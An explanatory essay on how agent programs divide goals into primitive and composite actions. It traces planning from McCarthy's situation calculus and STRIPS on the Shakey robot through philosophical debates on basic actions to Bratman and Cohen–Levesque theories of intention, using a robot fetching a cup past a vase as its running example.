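# Primitive and composite actions in agent programs: what an agent can do directly, and how goals are broken into plans

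## Primitive actions, composite actions and the example of fetching a cup

An agent program decides what a robot or other artificial agent does next. A primitive action is one the program can start directly, without choosing any further steps, such as closing a gripper. A composite action is one it carries out by doing other actions, such as bringing someone a cup. Anyone who builds an agent program has to decide which actions are primitive and give the program a way to break larger goals down into them. Researchers have worked on both problems since the 1960s, at first mostly for robots and lately also for programs built on language models, which are trained on text and can write plans and operate other software.

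An agent's action set is the complete list of its primitive actions. The granularity of the set is how much each action does, from a small movement of a motor to a whole errand.

### The basic terms

*Intelligent Agents* (2010), a set of lecture notes from the University of Maryland, gives the usual definition of an agent program, which comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence. An agent receives percepts through its sensors and acts through its actuators. The agent function, f : P* → A, assigns an action to every possible history of percepts, and the agent program runs on the physical machine to produce f. The definition takes the set of actions A as given and doesn't specify how long an action lasts, so it could be a millisecond or an afternoon.

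For the remaining terms a good guide is *Acting, Planning, and Learning*, a 2025 textbook by Ghallab, Nau and Traverso. A state is a description of the world at one moment, which they write as a list of variables with their values: the robot is in the living room, the door is closed. An action takes the world from one state to another. Its preconditions are what must hold before the agent can do it, and its effects are the values it changes. Any variable that the effects leave out keeps its old value, a convention that will matter shortly. A goal is a set of conditions, and any state that meets them all will do. A plan is a finite sequence of actions, ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩. It solves the problem if the agent can do each action in the state that the previous one produces, and if the last state meets the goal. (The notation is a close relative of that of STRIPS, an early planning program.)

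This simple model assumes that the world changes only when the agent acts, that every action has one predictable outcome, and that the agent always knows the current state. Ghallab and colleagues concede that few real environments, if any, meet these assumptions. They also note that actions that fit the model must be more abstract than the commands that drive a robot's motors, because motor commands do not meet them.

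### A robot, a cup and a vase

A household robot is in the living room with its user, who asks for the cup on the kitchen table. Two routes lead to the kitchen. One has a closed door. The other is an open passage, but a stool with a vase on it blocks the way.

The goal is a single condition, that the user has the cup. What a plan for it looks like depends on the action set.

| Action set | A plan for the cup | What the planner must decide | What it can no longer decide | What a person reading the plan sees |
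|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor commands | Thousands of wheel speeds, joint positions and gripper settings | Everything, down to the distance it keeps from the vase | Nothing that the hardware allows | Columns of numbers |
| Go, open, move, grasp, hand over | Go to the door, open the door, go to the kitchen, grasp the cup, go to the user, hand over the cup | Which route to take, and in what order to do things | How to turn the handle, how fast to drive, how to grip | Six named steps and the obstacle the robot will deal with |
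| Fetch | Fetch the cup | Whether to fetch, and what | The route, and with it the fate of the vase | The request over again |

A plan written in motor commands specifies every movement, which makes it nearly impossible to compute. If the controller takes 50 commands a second and the errand lasts two minutes, the plan has 6,000 commands. With only two options for each command, the number of possible sequences has more than 1,800 digits. Six steps with ten options each give a million sequences, which a computer can search easily. *Acting, Planning, and Learning* has a diagram of the steps within a single "open door" action: the robot identifies the type of door, moves close to the knob, grasps it, turns it, keeps it turned while pulling and backing away, and lets go. Some of these steps must happen at the same time, so a plain sequence cannot express them. Many also depend on facts that the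 robot does not yet have. Nau, Ghallab and Traverso (2015) point out in *Blended Planning and Acting* that the robot finds out whether a door slides or swings, and what handle it has, only by going there and looking, and that it may not discover the door is locked until it tries to open it.

The middle set avoids most of this. According to *Embodied AI Agents* (2025), planners that reason about changes such as "the drawer is open" and ignore the movements in between have less to search, and the same abstract actions recur in other tasks. Working robots use sets of about this size. The robot in *EMPOWER* (2024), a wheeled machine with one gripper, has five primitives (navigate, grab, drop, pull and push), and its software translates every action name in a plan into one of them. A step named "open" would have to become a pull or a push.

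With the middle set the robot has two plans for the cup. It can open the door, or it can go to the passage and move the stool, and the other steps are the same. Both plans have six steps. If every action costs the same, which is the default in *Acting, Planning, and Learning*, the planner has no reason to prefer one to the other. The designer could add a second condition to the goal, that the vase is still standing. Whether that helps depends on how the designer has described the actions:

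```
open(door)
  preconditions: robot at door, door closed, hand empty
  effects:       door becomes open

move(stool)
  preconditions: robot at passage, passage blocked, hand empty
  effects:       passage becomes clear
```

The effects listed for "move" don't include the vase. Variables that aren't mentioned are assumed to keep their values, so the planner will predict that the vase is still safely on the stool after the move, whatever actually happens to it. A broken vase would be a side effect, a change that the agent causes but that isn't part of its goal. A person who reads "move the stool" in the plan is better placed to foresee this than the planner, because people remember what they have put on their stools. The door route has the smaller side effect of leaving the door open, and no action in the set can close it.

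*The actor's view of automated planning and acting* (Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, 2014) makes a more basic complaint about sets of this kind, directed at its own field. It says planning researchers had in effect assumed that robot makers would package motor commands into tidy actions such as "goto", "take" and "put", and had built on that assumption. The makers had not provided such actions. A "goto" may or may not need a planned path, and it can require different ways of steering and avoiding obstacles in different places. It may also change once the robot is holding something. For example, driving to the kitchen with an empty hand and driving back with a full cup are different jobs, though both appear as "goto" in the plan.

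With "fetch" as the only action, the plan no longer includes the choice between the door and the stool. *An Information-Space Perspective to Scene Graph Sufficiency for Robotic Task Planning* (2026) defines a "motion primitive" as a function σ that assigns to every state x a finite sequence of lower-level actions, σ(x) = (u₁, …, u_N). A planner can then treat σ as one action, and its model need not represent the intermediate states. If "fetch" is such a function, its programmer chose between the routes when writing it, perhaps before anyone bought the vase. Under this definition, the starting state also determines the whole sequence, so a robot that discovers that the door is locked only when it gets there needs a routine that can change course partway.

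Nau (2025), in *Introduction*, the first set of lecture slides for the textbook, describes the traditional view in planning that carrying out an action "is just execution", and gives a case where that view is good enough. In the warehouses of Kiva Systems, now part of Amazon, robots follow bar-code stickers on the floor, slide under a shelving unit, lift it and carry it to a human worker. The engineers arranged the warehouses to make these actions predictable. Living rooms aren't arranged that way, so a "fetch" that works in a warehouse may go wrong in a home.

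### Three meanings of "primitive"

The word "fetch" can mean a whole errand or one step of it. In the cup example, it covers the whole errand. In *Automated Planning and Acting*, a 2016 textbook by Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, a robot brings an object to another room by steps such as "navigate to", "fetch" and "deliver", so fetching covers only getting hold of the object. Ghallab and colleagues made the general point in 2014 that an action that is primitive at one level of an agent may be a complex task at the level below. An agent that has learned to do something complicated can also turn it into a routine that it then runs without deliberation, which is why the 2016 textbook treats the line between deciding and executing as movable.

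People can still confuse each other when they have the same level in mind, because they call an action primitive for three different reasons. They may mean that the program can run it directly. Actions of this kind are called "commands" in the 2016 textbook. They may mean that the planner has a description of the action's preconditions and effects and treats it as a single step. Or they may mean that the action appears as one item in a log or approval request shown to a person.

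The textbooks distinguish a descriptive model of an action, which gives the conditions under which it is feasible and the effects it may have, from an operational model, which specifies how to perform it. A person planning to take a book from a shelf needs to know which shelf it is on and whether it is within reach, but to take it they also have to find room for their fingers. According to Nau and colleagues, many systems from the early 1970s onwards treated the steps of a plan as directly executable, and most of the later systems that added operational models kept them in a separate notation from the planner's, so the two models of an action could be inconsistent.

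The third ground has become important with language-model agents, which act largely by calling software tools. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting such agents to tools, recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. The person therefore allows or refuses each call as a whole, however much the tool does once it starts.

"Fetch" can be primitive on any one of these grounds and not on the others. If the robot's maker supplies a finished fetching routine without describing what it does, the program can run it, but the planner cannot tell whether the robot must start with an empty hand or whether the routine will move furniture. Conversely, if the planner has a description of fetching ("needs to know where the cup is; afterwards the user has it") but the robot has no such routine, the planner can put "fetch" into a plan, but the robot cannot carry it out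 until something breaks the step down further. *Acting with Hierarchical Refinement* (Nau, 2025) describes a similar case, in which "fetch" is a task with stored ways of doing it, and the robot's hardware accepts only commands for moving, perceiving, taking and putting.

The user's phone may display one line, "Fetch cup from kitchen?", with a button to allow it, while the program carries out "go", "move" and "grasp". The user has then approved a step that exists only on the screen. Conversely, a single routine may write hundreds of lines to a log, and a reader could mistake each line for a separate decision.

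A description of a tool's effects can influence what the person gets to see. A March post on the Model Context Protocol blog (2026) explains that an agent's software might approve a tool automatically if a trusted supplier has marked it as read-only, and might ask for confirmation if it is marked "destructive". A supplier could honestly leave the "destructive" mark off a fetching tool, since most fetching destroys nothing. The previous autumn's version of the standard, Model Context Protocol (2025), tells developers to treat such descriptions as untrusted unless they come from a trusted source. It adds that users should understand what a tool does before they authorize it, which for "fetch" would mean knowing about the stool.

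### Two questions

Which actions should be primitive is a recurring question in the history of agent programs. In the cup example, coarse actions make planning feasible and plans short enough to read. But they also take choices away from the planner and hide them from the reader, including the choice between the door and the vase, which the user would probably like to know about.

An agent can commit to a goal before anyone has worked out the steps. A commitment in an agent program is a decision to do something, or to bring something about, that the agent keeps unless a stated reason to drop it arises. When the robot agrees to bring the cup, it has not yet chosen a route, but any route will require it to enter the kitchen and grasp the cup. It may also have to move the stool. Researchers have found ways to compute lists of what a composite action must do and what it may do.

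People often act on goals they have only partly planned. Ghallab and colleagues describe a traveller going from Trento in Italy to Canberra, who books the long flight but leaves open how to get from Sydney airport to the bus. This is sensible as long as the traveller can be confident of working that out on arrival. It is less sensible where a mistake cannot be undone, and the 2025 textbook includes high costs and irreversible actions among the cases that call for a complete plan before the agent starts. A vase on a stool is a small example, but a robot whose plan is just the word "fetch" cannot recognize it. In 2014 Ghallab, Nau and Traverso listed as an open problem how an agent could represent which steps it needs to work out, and in how much detail, before it commits to a plan.

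## Basic actions in philosophy and in the first planning programs, 1959 to 1972

In the 1960s, philosophers studying human action asked where breaking a goal into steps has to stop. Arthur Danto pointed out that people do many things by doing something else, such as moving a stone by pushing against it or lighting a room by flipping a switch. He argued that a series of such actions must end, because a person who always had to do something else first could never begin. He called the actions at the end of the series basic actions, which a person does without doing anything else as a means.

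A similar argument applies to knowledge. *Basic Action and Practical Knowledge* (Small, 2018) uses the example of a Gibson, a martini with a cocktail onion. Someone may know that you make a Gibson by mixing a martini and adding the onion, but they can't act on this unless they know how to mix a martini. If that knowledge is another recipe of the same form, the same problem arises. Even an infinite supply of recipes wouldn't solve it, so at some point the person has to know how to do something directly.

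Danto thought that basic actions were movements of the body, and Donald Davidson agreed. In *Agency* (1971), Davidson calls them primitive actions and answers two objections. The first is that people move a finger by contracting muscles, so moving the finger isn't primitive. Davidson replies that contracting the muscles is moving the finger, not something that causes the person to move it. The second is that tying a shoelace can't rest on finger movements alone, since hardly anyone can describe those movements or make them without a lace. Davidson replies that we can always describe the person as moving their body in just the way required to tie the lace. He concedes that such descriptions are trivial. They identify the event, which is all he needs, but they wouldn't help a programmer who wanted a robot to tie laces.

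Other philosophers have identified different actions as basic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Action*, some count a whole skilled act, such as tying one's shoes, and others count only the attempt to move.

### One action or several

In Davidson's example, a man moves his finger and so flicks a switch, turns on a light, illuminates a room and alerts a prowler. Davidson holds that the man performed one action, moving his finger, and that the other descriptions refer to the same action by its effects. In his words, "we never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature". The man's action was intentional under some of these descriptions but not under others, such as "alerting the prowler".

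Joel Feinberg had used the term "accordion effect" for the way people can stretch or squeeze a description of an action. If a man turns a key and opens a door, which startles Smith so badly that Smith dies, one can say that the man turned the key or that he killed Smith. Davidson noticed that this works only for agents. If a batter hits a ball through a window, we say that the batter broke the window, but not that the bat did. The agent must also have done something intentionally. A naval officer who presses a button to order tea and fires a torpedo by mistake has sunk a ship, but an officer thrown against the button by a wave has not. Davidson objected to the image of stretching, though, because an action that grew to include Smith's fright would last longer than the turn of a key and so could not be the same event.

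Alvin Goldman, in *A Theory of Human Action* (1970), instead counted flipping the switch and turning on the light as two acts, because they are acts of different kinds, and said that one "generates" the other. Causation is only one way this happens. When a candidate shakes his head at a meeting, convention makes the movement a refusal of the nomination. The refusal may disappoint his followers, and it may break a tradition simply because every earlier candidate accepted. He does all of these things at once, and Goldman drew them as a tree branching from a single movement. Baier (1972), in *Ways and Means*, reports Goldman's definition of a basic action as one that a person can perform without relying on knowledge of which acts generate which. Baier thought the notion of generation incoherent and denied that the basic actions were bodily movements.

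Both ways of counting actions have awkward results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates them with Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a man who pumps poisoned water into a house. On Goldman's view, pumping, pumping while smiling and pumping at noon are different kinds of act, so a man who smiles as he pumps at noon has done three pumpings. On Davidson's view, the man's moving his hands to work the pump is the same action as his poisoning the household. But he moved his hands before he poisoned anyone, so it seems to follow that he moved his hands before he moved his hands. Davidson's defenders can answer that this sentence is odd but not false, like "he married his widow", which is true of any man whose wife outlived him.

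In the cup example, suppose the robot moves the stool and the vase falls and breaks. On Davidson's test, the robot is an agent only if it acts intentionally. If it is an agent, it has broken the vase. Davidson would call moving the stool and breaking the vase one action, and Goldman would call them two. A designer can leave that question open. It matters more for an agent program that the planner's entry for "move" lists only one result, a clear passage, while under the accordion effect everything the movement causes can be described as something the robot did.

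Fetching a cup differs from these examples. The man at the switch makes one movement that has several results, whereas the robot does several things in turn. Going to the kitchen is part of fetching the cup, just as breaking an egg is part of making an omelette. Breaking the egg and making the omelette are not one action under two descriptions. The omelette example is Michael Thompson's, and he used such cases to question whether basic actions exist.

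### Is there a smallest intentional action?

Most philosophers accepted some version of Danto's argument until Thompson's book *Life and Action* appeared in 2008. Thompson admitted that dividing an action into parts seems to come to an end. Writing the word "action" includes writing the letter "a", and writing the letter doesn't appear to include any smaller thing that the writer does on purpose. He then gave an argument that the division never ends:

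1. Someone intentionally pushes a stone along a path from α to ω.
2. On the way they push it to β, the halfway point.
3. They push it to β intentionally. If a curtain hid the second half of the path, an onlooker could ask why they were pushing the stone to β, and they could answer, "Because I'm pushing it to ω."
4. Pushing the stone to β is therefore an intentional action in its own right, which they perform for the sake of the longer one.
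5. The same reasoning applies to γ, halfway between α and β, and to every halfway point after that.

Raising an arm also moves it from one position to another, so the argument covers the bodily movements that Danto and Davidson had thought basic. Small points out that the argument also applies to actions without movement, since someone who waits for a bus from noon until 12:07 has also waited until 12:02.

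Douglas Lavin added another objection in 2013. A basic action takes time, so various things happen in the course of it. By definition, the agent does none of them as a means to the action, so Lavin argues that they merely happen, and that the agent sets them going but has no further part in them as an agent. An example from Small helps show why this would be troubling. Someone slams a hand on a table, topples a domino and watches in horror as the rest of a friend's dominoes fall. They knocked the dominoes over, but after the slam they were only a spectator. If there had to be basic actions, then on Lavin's argument people would be spectators in the same way to the course of everything they do, including the slam. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to Marx's account of workers who are alienated from their own labour.

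Kieran Setiya replied to Thompson that the person pushing the stone doesn't care about β. They foresee that the stone will pass through it, but that isn't their means to anything. Hornsby (2013), in *Basic Activity*, goes further by considering what the person has to know. If someone had told them beforehand to push the stone to any particular point δ on the path, they would have had to find out where δ was. To do what they actually did, they needed only to be able to push, to keep track of where the stone was heading and to recognize the destination (beside the front door, perhaps) when they got there. So they did not push the stone to δ intentionally.

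Hornsby also thinks that Thompson misdescribes what happens while someone is acting. In her view, a person pushing a stone is engaged in one continuous activity, and arbitrary stretches of it are not separate actions, just as arbitrary portions of the liquid in a bottle are not separate objects. In one of her examples, a runner called Clare sets out with no distance in mind, notices after a quarter of a mile that the track has markings, and decides to run a mile. Clare runs a mile intentionally, so Thompson's account would require that she ran the first quarter because she was running a mile, but that was not why she ran it.

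What is basic, on Hornsby's view, is whatever a person can do "just like that", with no need for further knowledge of the means. This doesn't have to be quick. Someone who can walk and knows where the park is can set off for the park just like that, and someone who doesn't know the way cannot. Nor does a person need the whole route in mind. They can start out confident that they will know the next step when they come to it, like the traveller to Canberra who leaves the bus at Sydney airport for later. (Michael Bratman had already built a theory of intention around plans that people fill in as they go.)

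Small accepts the argument from the Gibson and takes no position on whether the replies to Thompson succeed. But he suspects that "skill" in accounts like Hornsby's either just names whatever stops the regress or leaves the details of an action outside the agent's control. He thinks a skilled action does have an order of means and ends, though in a different form from the one found in deliberation.

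The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three senses in which an action may be basic: no other action causes it, the agent does nothing else as a means to it, or the agent does not know how to do it by way of anything simpler. A baseball pitcher moves his hands as a means to pitching, but he may be unable to move them that way except by pitching. His pitch is then basic in the third sense, though not in the second. Thompson and Lavin attack the idea that some actions are basic in the second sense, while Hornsby's positive account is mainly about the third, so their disagreement looks less complete. The dispute is still open, but the claim about knowledge seems safer, since Small accepts it even though he thinks Thompson and Lavin have exposed a real problem.

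### Actions by stipulation

In 1959 John McCarthy published a proposal for a program called the Advice Taker, which would hold facts about the world as sentences of logic, deduce from them what it ought to do, and do it. His example was getting from a desk to an airport by walking to the car and then driving. He treated walking and driving as things the agent could do, without analysing them further.

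When McCarthy presented the paper in 1958, the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel commented that it rested on philosophical presuppositions. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) agree and treat this as a strength. They remark that philosophers have failed to reach agreement in 2,500 years, but that anyone trying to put a philosophy into a computer program must assume so much that most philosophy becomes irrelevant.

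Their formalism, the situation calculus, begins with a situation, s, which is the complete state of the universe at an instant. No program could describe one completely, so it works with facts about situations. A fluent is a function of situations. For instance, raining(x, s) is true if it is raining at place x in situation s. The central function is result(p, σ, s), the situation that comes about when p carries out the action σ, starting from s. In this notation, a rule for grasping the cup might be:

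```
at(Robot, Table, s) ∧ on(Cup, Table, s) ∧ hand-empty(Robot, s)
    → holding(Robot, Cup, result(Robot, grasp(Cup), s))
```

In words, if the robot is at the table, the cup is on the table and the robot's hand is empty, then the robot will be holding the cup after grasping it. The rule doesn't describe how to grasp anything. The expression "grasp(Cup)" is only a name, and its place in the rule makes it an action.

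McCarthy and Hayes combine actions into strategies as programmers combine instructions, with loops and tests. One of their strategies is to walk 17 blocks south, turn right and keep walking until the sign reads "Chestnut Street". It treats walking one block as a single action. They then rewrite every action α as an assignment, s := result(p, α, s), where s is the state of the world. A computer can change its other variables by writing to its memory, but it can change s only by acting. Reasoning stops at each of these assignments, and something outside the formalism has to carry out the action. With enough facts about the streets, a program could prove in advance that the strategy would get someone home.

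They also consider a program that doesn't look for strategies itself. A person gives it a proof one step at a time, and it checks each step and acts once the proof has established that it should. They call it the Missouri program, after the motto "Show me". Whoever wrote the proof could see in advance exactly what would lead the program to act.

Knowledge caused difficulties here too. One can prove in the formalism that turning the dial of a safe to the right combination opens it, but someone who doesn't know the combination can't use the proof. McCarthy and Hayes therefore count a strategy as feasible only if it refers to the person's own idea of the combination, and they add a separate condition that this idea is correct. Hornsby makes a similar point 44 years later about the way to the park.

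A harder problem was to state what an action leaves unchanged. In one of McCarthy and Hayes's examples, a person looks up a friend's number in the phone book and dials it. At the start, the person has a telephone and the friend is at home. McCarthy and Hayes could not prove that the two would end up in conversation, because none of their premises implied that the person still had the telephone after opening the book, or that the friend was still at home. They added statements that both remained true and called the additions "quite ad hoc". A program may need such a statement for each fact that each action leaves unchanged. For the cup errand, six actions and ten facts could require nearly 60 statements. McCarthy and Hayes called this the frame problem.

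### A STRIPS operator for the cup

Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson of the Stanford Research Institute avoided most of those statements in STRIPS, which they published in 1971. A state in STRIPS is a list of facts. An operator, the planner's model of an action, works like an instruction for editing the list. It has a precondition, a delete list of the facts that the action makes untrue, and an add list of the facts that it makes true. Everything else stays as it was. This is the source of the convention about unmentioned variables in the cup example. An operator for grasping could be:

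```
grasp(x, y, r)
  precondition: in(robot, r), in(y, r), on(x, y), hand-empty
  delete list:  on(x, y), hand-empty
  add list:     holding(x)
```

Suppose that the robot has opened the door and reached the kitchen. The planner's state is then:

```
in(robot, kitchen)    in(table, kitchen)    on(cup, table)
hand-empty            open(door)            in(stool, passage)
on(vase, stool)
```

The planner sets x to the cup, y to the table and r to the kitchen. All four preconditions are on the list, so the operator applies. The planner removes "on(cup, table)" and "hand-empty" and adds "holding(cup)":

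```
in(robot, kitchen)    in(table, kitchen)    holding(cup)
open(door)            in(stool, passage)    on(vase, stool)
```

The vase stays on its stool without anyone having to say so, and in this case that is right.

The convention can cause errors about things other than the vase. If the state had included "in(cup, kitchen)", that fact would have remained after the robot carried the cup back to the living room, unless the operator for driving deleted it. A designer can avoid this by leaving the cup's room out of the state and having the program deduce it from where the robot is and what it is holding. Sacerdoti (1981), in *Automatic Problem Solving*, lists this kind of deduction as one of a planner's three basic capabilities, along with keeping track of states and modelling actions.

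STRIPS searched for plans by means-ends analysis, as the earlier General Problem Solver had. The planner looks for the difference between the current state and the goal, and picks an operator that would reduce it. If the operator's preconditions don't hold yet, they become a new goal. In the cup example, the user doesn't have the cup, and "hand over" would change that. The robot must be holding the cup to hand it over, so the planner picks "grasp". The robot must be in the kitchen to grasp the cup, so the planner picks "go", which requires an open door.

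The robot must also be beside the user to hand over the cup. This is true at the start but stops being true as soon as the robot leaves, so a planner that marks this condition as met first will have to achieve it again later. Here the mistake adds little work. In larger problems, according to Sacerdoti, goals with several conditions were among the most demanding things for planners to handle, because the planner usually had no good basis for choosing which condition to work on first. His program ABSTRIPS planned for the most important conditions first.

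This search looks much like the reasoning from ends to means that philosophers describe, but it stops for a different reason. A person working out how to do something continues until they reach things they can simply do. In STRIPS, every operator already counts as something the robot can simply do, so the search never breaks "grasp" into smaller movements. It works back through preconditions until it finds an operator the robot can use in its present state.

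### Shakey's layers

Other programs handled those movements. Fikes and Nilsson wrote STRIPS for Shakey, a wheeled robot that the Stanford Research Institute developed between 1966 and 1972. Shakey had a television camera, a range finder and bump sensors. It had no arm, so it moved boxes by pushing them around a few specially prepared rooms.

The lowest layer of the robot Shakey's software consisted of simple commands that rolled it forward, turned it or tilted its camera. Above these was a library of routines for jobs such as going through a doorway or pushing a box to a given place. The operators in STRIPS corresponded to these routines. STRIPS put the operators in order, and another program, PLANEX, then ran the routine for each step and checked the results.

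A routine could do a good deal that its operator didn't mention. On the way to a doorway it might work out a path around some boxes, or take a picture to correct the robot's estimate of its own position. STRIPS had no model of any of this, and it did not need one. It could search among a handful of operators while the routines dealt with small errors as they arose. An engineer could also improve a routine without touching the planner, provided that the preconditions and effects stayed the same. (A later version of STRIPS could even save a finished plan and use it as an operator.)

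The same separation meant that a plan contained little about what the robot would physically do. Someone who read it before a run could see which doorway Shakey would use, but not how close it would pass to a box on the way. PLANEX compared the world with the plan during the run, so it could repeat a failed step, or skip ahead if someone had already moved a box to where it was supposed to go. But it checked only the facts that the remaining steps and the goal depended on. If Shakey's software had been running the household robot, PLANEX would have detected that the cup was missing from the robot's hand, because handing over the cup requires holding it, but it would not have responded to a broken vase, because nothing later in the plan depends on the vase.

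Researchers soon wanted the layers to work together more closely. Sacerdoti, who had worked at the same institute, expected the field to move towards "more intimate integration" of making plans, carrying them out and repairing them.

### Basic for a person, primitive for a program

Danto and Davidson were looking for the basic actions of any human agent, regardless of what that person had learned. The programmers needed a list of primitive actions for one program. Nobody can refute the claim that "grasp" is primitive in a STRIPS planner, because the programmer makes it primitive by writing the operator. But the preconditions and effects listed in that operator can be wrong.

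Thompson's argument does not work against such a list. A robot that drives from the door to the table passes the halfway point, but the planner has no action for driving to that point unless somebody writes one. The lower-level driving routine may well have a waypoint there, so how finely the trip divides depends on which program one looks at.

Lavin's objection, however, describes Shakey fairly well. He argued that if there were basic actions, people would have to hand their work to some other power and, at best, watch it get done. STRIPS was designed to leave the execution of its plans to the routines, and it had no way to monitor them.

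Hornsby's account is the closest of the philosophical ones to what programmers do. It makes what is basic depend on what a particular agent knows, and Small notes that philosophers widely accept that people differ in what they can do directly and that this changes as they learn. But a person who pushes a stone directly also keeps track of where it is going and can use whatever else they know while pushing. An operator doesn't include these abilities automatically. For example, a person who can fetch a cup without thinking about it will probably still notice a vase in the way, but a robot with "fetch" as an operator will check for one only if somebody wrote the check into the routine.

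## What an agent can commit to: intentions, AGENT0 and PLACA, 1987 to 1993

STRIPS took a goal as input, returned a plan and stopped. It kept no record that anyone had accepted the goal. Such a program has no basis for deciding whether to keep pursuing a goal that becomes difficult, or whether to turn down a second goal that conflicts with the first. Researchers began to address this in the late 1980s, drawing on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of what accepting a goal involves.

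### Intentions as partial plans

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Bratman argued that an intention about the future is a distinct state of mind that can't be reduced to beliefs and desires. In one of his examples, quoted in lecture slides by Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013), a desire to play basketball this afternoon has to compete with the person's other desires. Someone who intends to play has settled the matter. They normally stop weighing the pros and cons, and when the afternoon arrives they go and play.

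A person can intend to do something before deciding how to do it. People have little time to think and can't foresee much, so Bratman thought it sensible to decide on the large things first and work out the details later, as the traveller to Canberra does.

Bratman held that a rational agent with an intention like this must work out how to carry it out in time. If the robot intends to deliver the cup by 10:15, it has to choose a route while there is still time to use one. It must also keep its intentions consistent with one another and with its beliefs. If someone now asks the robot to stay in the living room until 10:30 and hold a lamp, it should refuse because this conflicts with delivering the cup, without comparing the merits of the two errands. It also should not reconsider the delivery whenever it learns something new.

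This stability can lead an agent to use means it would have rejected at the outset, simply because it has already settled on the end. Bratman's answer was to judge an agent by its general habits of reconsidering. A good habit will sometimes lead the agent to carry on when reconsidering would have changed its mind, but it may still be worth having because it saves deliberation.

Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack turned the theory into a design for a program in 1988. The design centres on a store of the agent's current plans, which may be incomplete. A means-end reasoner proposes options for filling the gaps in those plans, and an opportunity analyser proposes useful things to do that are unrelated to them. A filter then removes any option that is incompatible with the existing plans. A deliberation process compares the remaining options and adds its choice to the store.

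For the cup, the means-end reasoner would propose the door and the stool. If the robot detected that the dishwasher had finished, the opportunity analyser might propose unloading it, and the filter would remove that option because the job takes half an hour. A filter on its own would also remove "put out the fire", so the design includes an override, a set of conditions under which an option goes to deliberation even though it conflicts with a current plan. The designer must make the override sensitive enough that the robot responds to a fire, but not so sensitive that it keeps stopping to deliberate.

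The door and the stool both pass the filter, since either would deliver the cup. Only the deliberation process could reject the stool to protect the vase, and only if the robot believed that moving the stool put the vase at risk.

### Cohen and Levesque's persistent goals

Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque set out to state Bratman's ideas precisely in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990). Their logic describes an agent by means of possible worlds, each of which is a complete course of events. An agent believes whatever is true in all the worlds it considers possible. From those worlds it chooses some, and its goals are whatever is true in all the chosen ones. They write BEL(x, p) for "x believes p" and GOAL(x, p) for "p is true in all of x's chosen worlds". A persistent goal is then:

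```
P-GOAL(x, p)  =   GOAL(x, LATER p)
                ∧ BEL(x, ¬p)
                ∧ BEFORE( BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p),
                          ¬GOAL(x, LATER p) )
```

The first two lines mean that the agent has chosen futures in which p comes true, and believes that p isn't true yet. The rest is the commitment that the agent won't give up the goal before it believes either that p is now true or that p never will be (□¬p). If p is "the user has the cup", the robot may stop once it believes that the user has the cup or never will.

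Cohen and Levesque recognized that an agent committed in this way would be fanatical. A robot would keep trying to get the cup even if the user had lost interest and gone to bed. They therefore defined a second version, in which the goal is relative to a condition q and the agent may also give up once it believes that q is false. For the cup, q could be "the user still wants it".

They defined an intention as a special kind of persistent goal. An agent that intends to do an action is committed to having done it, and to having believed, just beforehand, that it was about to do it. An agent can also intend to bring about a condition, such as being rich, with only a vague idea of how. It is then committed to having done something that made the condition true and that it was not trying to avoid. The last requirement deals with an old philosophical example in which a man on his way to murder his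 uncle accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. The uncle is dead, as the man wanted, but the man has not carried out his intention.

### The tooth and the pain

Someone who goes to the dentist to have a tooth filled expects it to hurt but doesn't intend to be hurt. It isn't obvious that Cohen and Levesque's logic can respect this difference:

1. The patient has chosen to have the tooth filled, so the dentist fills it in all of the patient's chosen worlds.
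2. The patient believes that a filling hurts. In every world the patient considers possible, if the dentist fills the tooth, there is pain.
3. The chosen worlds are among the worlds the patient considers possible.
4. There is therefore pain in all of the chosen worlds, which makes pain one of the patient's goals.

Cohen and Levesque accept this conclusion but deny that the pain is a persistent goal. If the dentist offers an anaesthetic, the patient no longer believes that the filling will hurt and can choose futures with a filling and no pain. The patient then gives up the "goal" of pain without believing that the pain has already happened or that it never could. An agent can drop a persistent goal only if it believes one of those two things, so the patient was never committed to the pain. An intention is a kind of persistent goal, so the patient didn't intend the pain either.

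Bratman had made the same distinction with two imaginary bomber pilots. Both attack a munitions factory, and both know the bombs will kill the children in the school next door. One wants the children dead in order to terrorize the enemy, and the other wants only to destroy the factory. The first pilot has to work out how to make sure the children die. He must reject any other move, such as a troop movement nearby, that would cause the enemy to evacuate them, and if they survive he may have to try again. The second pilot does none of this, although he expects the same deaths.

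If the robot decides to move the stool and believes that the vase will fall, it is in the second pilot's position. It needn't plan how to break the vase, and if the vase survives, it won't then try to break it. The definition of intention doesn't require the robot to look for a route that spares the vase, to give the vase any weight in choosing between routes, or to warn the user. The theory treats a broken vase the same way as a stool that now stands half a metre to the left. Bratman didn't think his second pilot was blameless, since people are responsible for much that they foresee without intending it. A designer who wants the robot to take account of foreseen damage has to build that into its goals or its deliberation.

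### Objections to the definition

Many readers objected to the fourth step of the argument. If the worlds an agent chooses are always among the worlds it considers possible, everything it believes is one of its goals. Shoham (1993), in *Agent-oriented programming*, notes this consequence and contrasts it with his own logic, in which an agent may believe that the sun will rise tomorrow without having made any choice about it. One can reply that "goal" is a technical term here and that only persistent goals carry commitment, but then persistence alone must distinguish what an agent intends from what it merely expects.

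The solution to the dentist problem doesn't always work, because it relies on the patient being able to learn about anaesthetics. Imagine a patient who could never stop believing that fillings hurt. As long as the filling is in every world this patient chooses, the pain is too. The patient could drop the goal of pain while still believing that pain was possible, but only if the filling proved impossible. Yet the two patients differ only in how firmly they believe that fillings hurt, and this one doesn't seem to intend the pain any more than the other does.

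In 1991, Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff instead treated intention as a basic notion alongside belief and goal, rather than defining it in terms of them. Creel (2005), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, describes this as a general division among logics of agents: some take intention as basic and others build it from simpler notions. Rao and Georgeff required an agent to believe that its goals were possible, but did not require it to adopt everything it believed as a goal. In their logic, a patient can be certain that fillings always hurt and still have only the filling as a goal. Because the logic does not break intention down into simpler notions, the logician has to state separately how intentions relate to beliefs and when an agent may drop an intention.

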